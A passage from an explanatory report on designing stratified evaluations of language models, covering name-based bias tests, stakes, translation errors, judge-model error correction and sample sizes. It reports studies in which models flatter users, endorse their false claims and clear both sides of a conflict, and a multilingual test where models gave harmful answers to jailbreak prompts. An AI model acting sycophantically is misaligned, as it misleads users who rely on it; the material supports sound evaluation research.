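Eloundou and colleagues used real prompts and changed only the name that ChatGPT had stored for the user. They found no significant difference in response quality between genders or races. They measured stereotyping as the rate of ordinary stereotypes minus the rate of reversed ones (such as advising John to be a nurse and Mary to be a doctor), so random variation between responses cancelled out. This bias varied by task and was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the final models than before their last stage of training.

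The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, groups and outcomes. The difference in identity signals alone could explain much of the gap, since a biography is far more explicit about identity than a first name. Abeliuk and colleagues cite two newer studies, by Weeber and colleagues and by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different signals of demographic identity led to inconsistent conclusions about bias. They argue that researchers have treated names, writing style and stated identity as interchangeable when they should treat each as a separate attribute.

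In their own experiment, Abeliuk and colleagues asked three models for advice in Spanish, beginning each prompt with a Chilean name associated with a gender and, in part of the test, a social class. Most differences were small and not significant. The strongest were in employment advice, where GPT-4o mini's language was 0.48 standard deviations more positive for high-status names. Qwen-2.5-7B's was 0.37 standard deviations more positive for low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6-27B showed no significant difference in tone. Abeliuk and colleagues did not correct for all the comparisons across domains, models and measures, and they call the pattern across domains descriptive. Still, a study of either GPT-4o mini or Qwen-2.5 alone would have been misleading about how language models treat poorer users.

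Names also suggest several attributes at once. "María Quispe" suggests an ethnicity and a social class as well as a gender, so a test that varies names measures the response to all of these together. Job titles pose a different problem because they can be relevant to the answer. For example, an assistant may reasonably give a pharmacist more technical detail than it gives a patient.

The distinction between laypeople and professionals in the invented evaluation can cause this kind of problem. Suppose one prompt reads "I'm a pharmacist, and I think these two drugs are safe together", and its third-party version reads "I'm a pharmacist, and my colleague thinks these two drugs are safe together". The colleague may not be a pharmacist, so the assistant might agree more often with the first version because the person making the claim has relevant training. The measured effect for professionals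 would then combine deference to the user with deference to expertise. The evaluators can prevent this by giving the colleague the same profession as the user in every item.

Prompts from real users avoid caricature, but different groups, such as pharmacists and patients, ask different questions, and evaluators can't assign people to a profession at random. These prompts can show which users get worse answers, but matched prompts are better for finding out whether the model is reacting to the user.

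### Stakes

"High stakes" can mean a large sum of money or a severe harm. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) studied sums of money. It offered models a choice between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, 50% below and 50% above their average. It varied the guaranteed amount to find the point at which a model was indifferent between the two options. A model is risk-averse if it accepts a guaranteed amount smaller than the gamble's average payoff.

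They repeated this for gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout. The four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid the risk at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 would therefore take about $8.5 million for certain over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

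A test at small stakes would have missed this result. But the result doesn't show that the models made a mistake, because many people would want an adviser to be more careful with $10 million than with $10. When the right answer may depend on the stakes, evaluators can't call a measured change in behavior an error.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They multiplied all the penalties by the same number, using ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the best moves, so theory predicts no change in cooperation, but every model's cooperation rate changed. It ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20 and from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5.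 The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points, less than the individual rates of three of the models.

The multiplier also reversed the effect of describing the model as cooperative rather than selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 22 points less if its instructions described it as cooperative than if they described it as selfish. At larger scales, it cooperated 21 points more. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference went from −46 to +22 points.

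These reversals may have little to do with stakes. The largest changes occurred among the smallest penalties, which were written as decimals such as 0.02, and Han and colleagues could not separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written. Sensitivity to the multiplier also differed between prompt languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then asked the model to maximize a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat their five languages as five different prompts. Evaluators who represent stakes with numbers should test several notations, such as 0.02 years and one week, before drawing conclusions about stakes.

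The severity of an outcome can affect models' choices differently from its size. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, the bad outcome was only a lower quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and small changes in wording shifted the models' choices by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalized scale. The shift was at most 0.06 in matched scenarios where the same outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. They suggest, tentatively, that a stated consequence leads a model to treat the threshold as a line it must not cross, whereas a quantity alone leaves open how much caution is appropriate. They tested only three scenarios of each kind.

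Severity is the natural choice for the invented evaluation because the company worries about what happens when a user acts on a false belief. The evaluators can keep the claim fixed and change its setting, much as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept the professional rule fixed. For example, one user might be checking the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with the blood thinner warfarin for a quiz, while another believes it and is about to take both drugs. The evaluators also have to write low-stakes and high-stakes items in every domain. If health items were always serious and coding items always trivial, the evaluators couldn't tell whether the negative effect in coding came from the subject or the stakes.

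### Attributes that designers forget

Most evaluators use software to query the model directly through an application programming interface (API), but most users open an app, which may add its own instructions, filters and memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through an API.

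Klem and Peters sent the same descriptions of personal conflicts, taken from an online forum, to four models by both routes. They measured how often a model validated the writer, softened its criticism, accepted the writer's framing, or cleared both parties when each told their side of the same conflict. They call the last of these moral sycophancy. Averaged over the four measures, the rates were:

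| Model | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

DeepSeek's reversal comes from moral sycophancy, which was 43% in the app and 82.3% through the API. Like the other three, DeepSeek softened its criticism more often in the app. The main differences persisted when Klem and Peters repeated the app test and when they reduced the randomness of the API's responses. However, their experiment doesn't show which feature of the apps caused the differences. A company that wants to know how its assistant treats the public should test the app, even though this is slower and the app may change during the test.

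Evaluations also often leave out the number of turns. In a study that Klem and Peters describe, Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models and scored overt praise and sycophancy from 1 to 3. GPT-4o scored higher through the API (1.98) than in the app (1.66), and GPT-5 scored about the same in both. This looks like the reverse of the single-turn result for ChatGPT, but the models and the measure also changed, and Kirgis and colleagues reported no test of the difference.

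Long conversations are also harder to pair. Eloundou and colleagues limited their name test to the first message of each chat, because a different first response might have led the user to write a different next message. In the invented evaluation, the evaluators could script a second turn in which the user repeats the false claim or reports that the colleague has repeated it. This would show whether the assistant gives in to insistence, although a fixed script will sometimes fit badly with the assistant's first response.

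Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle an attribute that doesn't become a stratum. Evaluators can let it vary as it does in real use, which is easy but can leave it confounded with the strata. They can hold it constant, which removes the confounding but limits what they can conclude. For example, poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light alone would miss that disparity. Or they can vary it over the same range in the same way within every stratum, which gives the firmest conclusions but takes the most work. In the invented evaluation, evaluators might use only the app, vary the length and tone of the prompts equally in all 48 cells, and limit their claims to first responses.

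### Strata found by searching

Evaluators can use software to find groups of items on which the model fails, instead of choosing strata in advance. A typical search clusters the items by wording, or has a language model label them, and then ranks the groups by how well the evaluated model did on each. This can reveal problems nobody thought to list, such as failures on questions that contain a table.

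Eloundou and colleagues built a related tool that searches for differences between the responses to two groups of users. A language model proposes features that might distinguish the responses, such as simpler language. The procedure then removes near-duplicate features, labels many chats, keeps the features whose frequency differs significantly, and rates which may be harmful. Human raters did not entirely agree with the model about these features, so a person still needed to check what even a statistically clear finding meant.

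The main danger is that a search picks out cells whose estimates are high by chance. Suppose the true effect in the invented evaluation were +2.5 points in all 48 cells. Each cell's estimate has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the largest of 48 such estimates will on average exceed the truth by about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points. The search would report a "worst" cell with an effect of about +16.5, even though the true effect is the same in every cell. An algorithm that can also combine and redraw the groups has many more chances to find an extreme estimate.

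A group found this way is an exploratory result, so the evaluators have to confirm it on new items. If the effect was due to chance, the new estimate will tend to fall back toward +2.5. If the evaluators can't describe the group well enough to write new items for it, they can't confirm the finding or explain it to anyone else. Searching one half of the existing items and testing on the other half takes less work, but both halves reflect the habits of the people who wrote them.

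The same caution applies when people do the searching. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that disaggregated evaluation should be interactive, and lets users set their own priorities when comparing models on a leaderboard. This brings in concerns the designers would have missed. But a user who tries twenty ways of dividing the results and remembers the most striking one has run the same kind of search as the algorithm.

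### The objection to fixed categories

Some critics doubt that evaluators should sort people into groups at all, for reasons that Barocas and colleagues set out. Race and gender are social constructs, and their boundaries differ between societies and change over time. An evaluator who doesn't know how people identify may guess from their appearance or name, which can be wrong or demeaning. Some people may not want anyone to collect such data about them, even to expose unfair treatment. A single figure for women or for immigrants also hides many differences within each group.

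One reply is that abandoning the categories would hide real disadvantage. People face worse treatment because of race and gender, and an evaluator who refuses to use these categories can't find out whether a model adds to it. *Gender Shades* could not have shown how badly commercial software performed for darker-skinned women without classifying the photographs. Finer combinations of categories answer part of the complaint about uniformity, but they leave fewer items in each cell.

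Another reply is to classify the prompts instead of the people. Xu and colleagues define their 24 groups by how a question is phrased, so they can assign a prompt to the low-literacy group without guessing who wrote it. They treat the low-literacy prompts as a test of fairness, because such users are least able to notice missing information, and most other phrasings as tests of the model's robustness. Name tests are similar in that, as Abeliuk and colleagues put it, they measure how a model treats the user it perceives.

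With this solution, a finding that a model gives worse answers to low-literacy phrasing doesn't by itself show that people with low literacy get worse answers, because they may not write that way. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about observable features in general, noting that a result for short hair supports few conclusions about gender. To draw conclusions about a group, someone has to study how its members write, with their consent.

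Measuring groups may also encourage developers to exaggerate the differences between them. For models that predict the opinions of different groups, Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which the groups do not differ. A model that gives each group a distinct answer to such a question is stereotyping, and the evaluation should penalize it. The invented evaluation includes this check, because whether a claim is false never depends on who the user is.

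## Keeping scores comparable across strata

Suppose the invented assistant seems to endorse users' false claims less often in Swahili than in English. It may be more careful in Swahili, but the same gap could appear because the false claims in the Swahili items are easier to spot, a translator changed the items' meaning, the items describe unrealistic users, or the judge model misreads Swahili answers. Strata can also differ in their base rates, meaning how often the outcome a model has to detect occurs, and this changes most scores even for the best possible model. Each of these problems needs a separate check.

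### Harder items

The usual way to control for difficulty is to match the items, as Al Sahili and colleagues did when they ran the same prompts in 12 languages. But a model that writes poor Thai will give worse answers in Thai even when the questions are matched. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how much safety training reduces helpfulness in each language by comparing each model with a version of itself without that training. Both versions are weak in Thai, so the weakness largely cancels out. On harmless questions that merely look dangerous, safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English.

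In their results, one model, Qwen3, seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training barely took effect there, and it also gave more harmful answers. In the invented evaluation, an effect near zero in Swahili could similarly mean that the assistant never registered who was making the claim. The evaluators can test this by asking the assistant, in a separate run, who made each claim.

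Evaluators can't match items across domains, and pairing each item with its third-party version doesn't remove every difference in difficulty. If the assistant rejected 99% of the false coding claims made by third parties, the coding effect could not fall below −1 point, even if the assistant rejected every such claim from users. To prevent this, evaluators can put each claim to a few other models in a neutral form ("Is it true that ...?") and choose items so that the endorsement rate is similar in every domain. The coding items may then no longer be typical of the claims that programmers make.

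### Translation

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines machine translations of English test questions into the languages of the European Union. The researchers had language models mark the translation errors, then compared eight models' answers to the originals and the translations. Some errors changed what a question tested. In one French item, "wrong" in the moral sense became "faux", which means factually false. A Danish item asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance.

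Translation errors were associated with a 6 to 8 point lower chance of a correct answer, even after controlling for whether the model had solved the English original. GPT-5.2, the best of the automatic annotators, marked at least one error in 63% of cases. At 6.8 points per affected case, that is an average loss of about 4.3 points. The estimate is only a correlation, since a sentence that is hard to translate may also be hard to understand. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed, because the errors hurt them all about equally. The errors are therefore little concern when choosing between models, but in a comparison between languages, the whole 4.3 points would look like a weakness of the model outside English.

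Translation can also make an item easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that when software translates a question and its answer options separately, grammatical gender can reveal the right option, because only that option agrees with the question.

The most reliable check is for native speakers to compare each translation with the original. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a native speaker of each language reviewed all 440 test prompts and rewrote any that had changed in meaning. When there are too many items for this, reviewers need to check a random sample as well as the suspicious cases. In *IndicDBBench*, Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026) translated questions about Indian public databases into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, and used software to flag the translations that looked worst. Two native speakers judged every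 flagged translation and 200 random unflagged ones per language, and a third settled disagreements. They found a change of meaning in 37.7% of the flagged translations and 5.2% of the unflagged ones. Yet in every language except Marathi, most of the estimated errors (76% to 89%) were in unflagged translations, because there were so many more of them.

The estimated translation error rate ranged from 5.0% in Hindi to 12.7% in Marathi, so comparing scores in the two languages would partly measure translation quality. The software flagged 26% of the Marathi translations and at most 6.2% in any other language. Dawar and colleagues think it scores Marathi too low, because models did no better on the Marathi questions it did not flag, but their reviewers' labels suggest otherwise. If the software had underrated good Marathi translations, a smaller share of the flagged translations should have been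 wrong in Marathi than in the other languages, but the share was almost the same (37.3%).

Back-translation costs less than review by a native speaker. A second system translates the item back into English, and the evaluators compare the result with the original. This catches gross failures, such as text in the wrong script. But it was no better than chance at finding a set of clear defects that simple rules had identified. Many of these were translations that still contained instructions to the translating model, which are hard to catch this way because they come back as fluent English. A good back-translation score doesn't replace review by a native speaker.

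In the invented evaluation, an error that affects both versions of an item distorts the level more than the effect. Suppose mistranslation turns 10% of the false Swahili claims into true ones, and the assistant endorses these no matter who makes them. A level of 20% then becomes 28%, while an effect of 5 points becomes 4.5. An error in only one version is more dangerous. If a translator writes "I'm sure" for the user but "my colleague thinks" for the third party, the effect will also include the assistant's response to confidence. Reviewers should therefore see the two versions side by side.

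### Implausible users and settings

When evaluators cross attributes, they must fill every cell, including those that describe few real people, such as laypeople with high-stakes coding questions. If a prompt describes someone who has never programmed and is about to rewrite a hospital ventilator's software, the assistant may treat it as fiction or a test, and the result for that cell would then reflect the strangeness of the prompt.

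Translated items can become implausible too. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) notes that English names left in translated prompts produce an odd mixture of languages. One of its prompts about copyright involved a work by T. S. Eliot. The team evaluating Cantonese took the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016, so the prompt was no longer a request to break the law.

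To check whether prompts are equally realistic across strata, evaluators can ask people who belong to each stratum, such as Swahili-speaking pharmacists, how likely a real user would be to write each prompt. The raters shouldn't know what the test is about, and some of the prompts they rate should come from real users, so that the evaluators know what rating a genuine prompt receives. If the prompts in one cell score much lower than the rest, they need rewriting. If no rewriting helps, the cell probably has no users, and the evaluators can drop it.

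### The ten-language joint test

The copyright problem arose in a joint safety test that government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK published in January 2026. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered five kinds of harm: jailbreaking, or attempts to override the model's instructions (251 prompts); privacy (148); and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime (100 each). People and machines translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked them, although the Cantonese set was incomplete. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Human annotators then labeled the responses in each language, and their labels replaced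 the judge's where the two disagreed.

The published results label the models A and B without identifying which is which. On average, 85.1% of model A's responses and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. They did best on intellectual property in most languages.

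English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored below the best other language, by about 8% for model A and about 14% for model B. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the gap, as searching for the worst cell does. With 148 prompts, each rate also has a standard error of about 3 points. Different people labeled each language, so stricter English annotators could have produced part of the gap. However, Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote. They call their findings indicative because they had few annotators and, apart from a few consistency checks, ran each test only once per language.

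The judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Judge–human disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The worst result was for Japanese, which has plenty of training text, while Swahili was among the four languages at or below 5%. So evaluators can't use how widely a language is used to predict where a judge will fail. The most common disagreement involved responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The response explained how to store the hair and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator did not.

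A more detailed rubric may not solve this. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges with definitions of safety that differed from the usual one, such as treating a normally forbidden topic as safe. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. Evaluators who tell a judge to apply Canadian law to one stratum and Kenyan law to another should check that these instructions change its verdicts.

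Many researchers do not check their judge in each language. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. In two, they tested only whether the judge was consistent. In the other eight, they did not check the judge at all, and in three of those eight they used it on text in languages with little training data.

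Even the 23 papers often don't report reliability for each language. According to the review's notes, at least four give only a pooled figure. Three of these don't say which languages it includes, and the fourth combines English and German. Three more papers report reliability for only some of their languages, and two report it only for English, although one of those two concerns a judge for conversations in five languages.

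### How judge error creates a false gap

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. In the invented evaluation, sensitivity is the share of actual endorsements that the judge labels as endorsements, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. The rate that the judge reports is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

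Suppose the assistant endorses 20% of users' false claims in both English and Swahili, but the judge misses more of the endorsements in Swahili:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Endorsements the judge catches | 19% | 15% |
| Other responses it counts as endorsements | 4% | 4% |
| Observed rate | 23% | 19% |

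The assistant now seems 4 points more careful in Swahili, although it behaves identically in both languages. The judge is wrong about 9% of the Swahili responses, a rate that would have put Swahili in the middle of the joint test's table. A judge that is too generous and counts vague Swahili answers as endorsements will instead make the assistant seem less careful in Swahili. The review describes a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in languages with few resources or a non-Latin script.

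Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English this is 0.18/0.90 and for Swahili 0.14/0.70, both 20%. The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to judge models. Evaluators estimate the two error rates from a sample of responses that people have also labeled. The share of endorsements in this sample can differ from the share in the test, provided the judge errs at the same rates in both. Some other corrections, including the one used in prediction-powered inference, a popular method, become biased when the shares differ.

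Evaluators need human labels from every stratum so that they can estimate sensitivity separately for each one. If they pooled the two languages, they would use a sensitivity of 0.85 for both. The corrected rates would be 22.5% for English and 17.5% for Swahili, and the false gap would grow from 4 percentage points to 5.

People should also label the responses in the original language. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which examines how models respond to factual errors, two native speakers per language reviewed labels on 200 lines of responses. The reviewers sometimes changed the labels, and in a few cases the English criteria for pushing back or affirming did not transfer directly. Labelers face the same kind of question when they decide whether a polite Swahili answer endorses a claim.

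Correction makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected rate, where n is the number of test responses, m₁ the number of labeled endorsements and m₀ the number of other labeled responses:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

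The hypothetical evaluation has 800 items in each language. Suppose people label another 200 responses in each language, about 40 of which are endorsements. After correction, the standard error is 3.4 points for the Swahili rate (up from 1.4), 2.4 points for the English rate, and about 4.2 points for the gap between them. The correction removes the false 4-point gap, but with so few labels the evaluators could not have detected a real gap of that size.

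Two hundred human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.8 points, which is lower than the corrected judge's in Swahili but higher than its standard error in English. Lee and colleagues also found in real data that a judge's usefulness depends on its quality. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. In a stratum where the judge is poor, evaluators may do better to spend their budget on human labels.

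### What judge error does to an effect

Within one stratum, judge error is less harmful. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both versions of an item, the false endorsements largely cancel when the evaluators subtract one rate from the other, which leaves

observed effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect

The factor in parentheses is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. As long as the judge does better than chance, the measured effect shrinks but keeps its sign. A true effect of +5 points is measured as +4.5 in English and +3.5 in Swahili.

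Comparisons between strata, including comparisons of effects, don't have this protection. The evaluators would conclude that the assistant favors its users by a point more in English, although the true effects are equal. They can trust that the effects are positive, but they need to apply the correction before comparing the sizes of the effects.

The protection also disappears if the judge errs differently in the two conditions. In law, the assistant endorses 20% of users' false claims and 16% of third parties', a true effect of +4 points. If it words its agreement with users more gently, the judge might detect only 75% of those endorsements but 95% of the others. With a specificity of 0.95 in both conditions, the observed rates would be 19.0% and 19.4%, and the measured effect would be −0.4 points. The evaluators should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately for each condition.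 They can also remove any mention of who made the claim from the judge's input, though the assistant's response will sometimes reveal this.

### Why even an optimal model scores unequally

Even with good items and a perfect judge, scores can differ between strata because the strata contain different cases. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues examine this for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient is ill.

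Suppose patients come in two kinds. Those with clear symptoms have a 5% chance of being ill, and those with ambiguous symptoms have a 40% chance. No model can do better than to predict "healthy" for everyone, which is right for 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the ambiguous ones. If 80% of group A's cases are clear but only 50% of group B's are, then 12% of group A and 22.5% of group B are ill, and the best possible accuracy is

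group A: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

group B: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The model's predictions are as good as the information allows for every patient, yet the groups' scores differ by 10.5 points. A larger sample or better training would not close this gap. A developer could close it only by finding more informative symptoms or by making the predictions for group A worse.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison alongside the usual one. They reweight the whole population's results to match one group's mix of cases, then compare the reweighted figure with the group's actual result. Here, a population with half clear and half ambiguous cases would have an accuracy of 77.5%, the same as group B's, so the mix of symptoms explains the entire gap.

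The right variable to reweight by depends on why the groups differ, which evaluators have to know or assume. If the same symptoms mean the same risk in both groups, as here, they should reweight by symptoms. If the illness is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms in both, they should reweight by whether people are ill, though this works only if the model doesn't use group membership. If the same symptoms mean a different risk in each group, neither method explains the gap, and a model that ignores group membership will misjudge the risk for at least one group.

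Pfohl and colleagues found in US census data that differences in recorded characteristics explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted who earned over $50,000. These differences generally did not explain the gap when a model predicted who had public health insurance. For that task, including a person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group.

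Reweighting can also hide a model's failures. Suppose a model trained on too few ambiguous cases classifies all of them as ill and is right about only 40%. Accuracy falls to 84% in group A and 67.5% in group B. The reweighted comparison still shows no unexplained gap, because the model fails on ambiguous cases equally often in both groups. But better training would raise accuracy by 10 points in group B and only 4 in group A. Evaluators who saw only the reweighted comparison would miss a failure that harms group B more, which is why Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting both the reweighted and unweighted comparisons.

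Selection bias is harder to repair because it affects which cases enter the data. Suppose the company took its test items from user complaints. Professionals notice false answers more often than laypeople do, so many of the errors that laypeople received would never reach the test, and evaluators could not tell from the complaints how many were missing. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model that is optimal for each group in the selected data is also optimal for each group in the full population if selection depended only on the inputs or only on the group. This is no longer guaranteed if selection depended on the outcome together with either of these. Evaluators can correct the sample by reweighting only if they know how the selection worked, for instance because people checked a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone had complained.

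When evaluators compare languages, they have to reweight by something the languages share, such as topic or difficulty, rather than by the full text of the prompts. Reweighting needs cases that occur in both groups, and the text of a prompt always reveals its language. If evaluators reweighted by the full text, only the Swahili prompts themselves would resemble the Swahili prompts, so the comparison would show no gap however badly the assistant did.

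The invented evaluation avoids much of this by design. Every claim is false, so the base rate is the same in all 48 cells, and the claims in each language are translations of the same set. If the evaluators added true claims to test whether the assistant is too strict, they would need the same share of true claims in every cell.

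## Setting sample sizes and weights

The number of items a stratum needs depends on the smallest effect anyone would act on. If the company would add a warning to health answers for a 5-point effect but not for a 2-point effect, the health stratum needs enough items to detect a 5-point effect.

### The smallest detectable effect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true effect of a given size. Evaluators who accept a 5% risk of a false positive call an effect real when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all samples would give an estimate below that line. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero:

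smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × σ/√n

Solving for n gives the number of items:

n = (2.80 × σ / effect)²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses these formulas to compare two language models on the same questions, and they work equally well for comparing two versions of an item. In the invented evaluation, σ² is about 0.20, almost the same as the share of items whose two versions get different verdicts.

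| Result | Items | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2,400 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| One user type or stakes level | 1,200 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| One language | 800 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| One domain | 600 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| One cell | 50 | 6.3 | 17.7 |

Detecting a 5-point effect in one stratum takes about 630 items, and detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many. To detect a 5-point effect in each of the 48 cells, the evaluators would have to write about 30,000 items.

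An effect can be statistically significant in a test that was too small to detect it reliably. The law effect of +4 points is 2.2 standard errors from zero. But if the true effect is 4 points, a new test of the same size would find a significant effect only about 60% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked 40 comparisons between open models on a public leaderboard. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power.

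Evaluators don't know σ² before the test, so they estimate it in a pilot. If 20 of 100 pilot items get different verdicts, the true share of such items could plausibly be from 12% to 28%, and the number of items needed to detect a 5-point effect could be from 380 to 880. Planning for the larger number is safer. An imperfect judge model raises the number further. The Swahili judge in the earlier example would shrink a 5-point effect to 3.5 points, which takes more than twice as many items to detect. Testing many strata at once also raises the number, because evaluators then need a stricter threshold than 1.96.

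### What pairing saves

The assistant endorses 40% of false coding claims from users and 45% of those from third parties. If the two conditions used different claims, their variances would sum to 0.49, compared with 0.20 for paired items. The evaluators would need about 1,480 claims in each condition to match the precision of 600 pairs. In health they would need about 860. Pairing reduces the required sample size more in coding because the assistant endorses both versions of many coding items.

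In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala also warns against planning a paired test by taking the sample size from a formula that includes only one condition's variance and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the conditions. In a worked example, this shortcut gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028. Evaluators can avoid the mistake by calculating the variance of the paired differences directly, as above.

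### Intervals for small cells

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that estimates follow a normal distribution. In small samples, this assumption makes the interval too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true scores and found that with 100 questions, only 92.5% of these intervals contained the true score.

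The interval fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If the assistant endorsed none of a cell's 50 claims, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, implying certainty that the assistant never errs. The Wilson interval would instead run from 0% to about 7%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single rate, and a Bayesian method for paired differences. Their main simulations favor the Bayesian methods by drawing the true scores from the distribution these methods assume. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

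A cell in the invented evaluation has about 10 items whose two versions get different verdicts. If 8 of these favor the user and 2 favor the third party, the effect is +12 points and the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.05. However, 10 flips of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 11% of the time. An exact test would need a 9-to-1 split, or 16 points, to reach significance. But the approximation is good enough for the domains. Kotawala found that five common tests, run on 500 paired items, had false-positive rates within 1.1 points of the intended 5%.

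### Items that share a source

All of these calculations assume that items are independent. Often they are not, because evaluators produce many items from one template, document or claim. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how much more alike two items from one source are than two items from different sources. It is 0 if a shared source makes no difference and 1 if items from the same source always get the same score. With m items per source, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

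design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 600 health items were 60 false claims in ten wordings each, and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 600 items would give about the same precision as 162 independent ones. The standard error would be 3.5 points instead of 1.8, and the smallest detectable effect would be 9.8 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing several problems from the same source, using a small mathematics model's results on school problems. Researchers had generated the problems from templates by changing names and numbers. Across repeated samples of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, about half of the ordinary 95% confidence intervals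 missed the true score. The correlation between results from the same source was 0.74 for these templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository, so evaluators have to estimate it for their own kind of source.

Evaluators should estimate how much templates vary from a pilot or from earlier results. When Qiu used a pilot to widen the intervals, between 93% and 98% of them contained the true score. Only 85% did when the estimate came from the ten templates in the test itself, because ten templates are too few to estimate the variation well.

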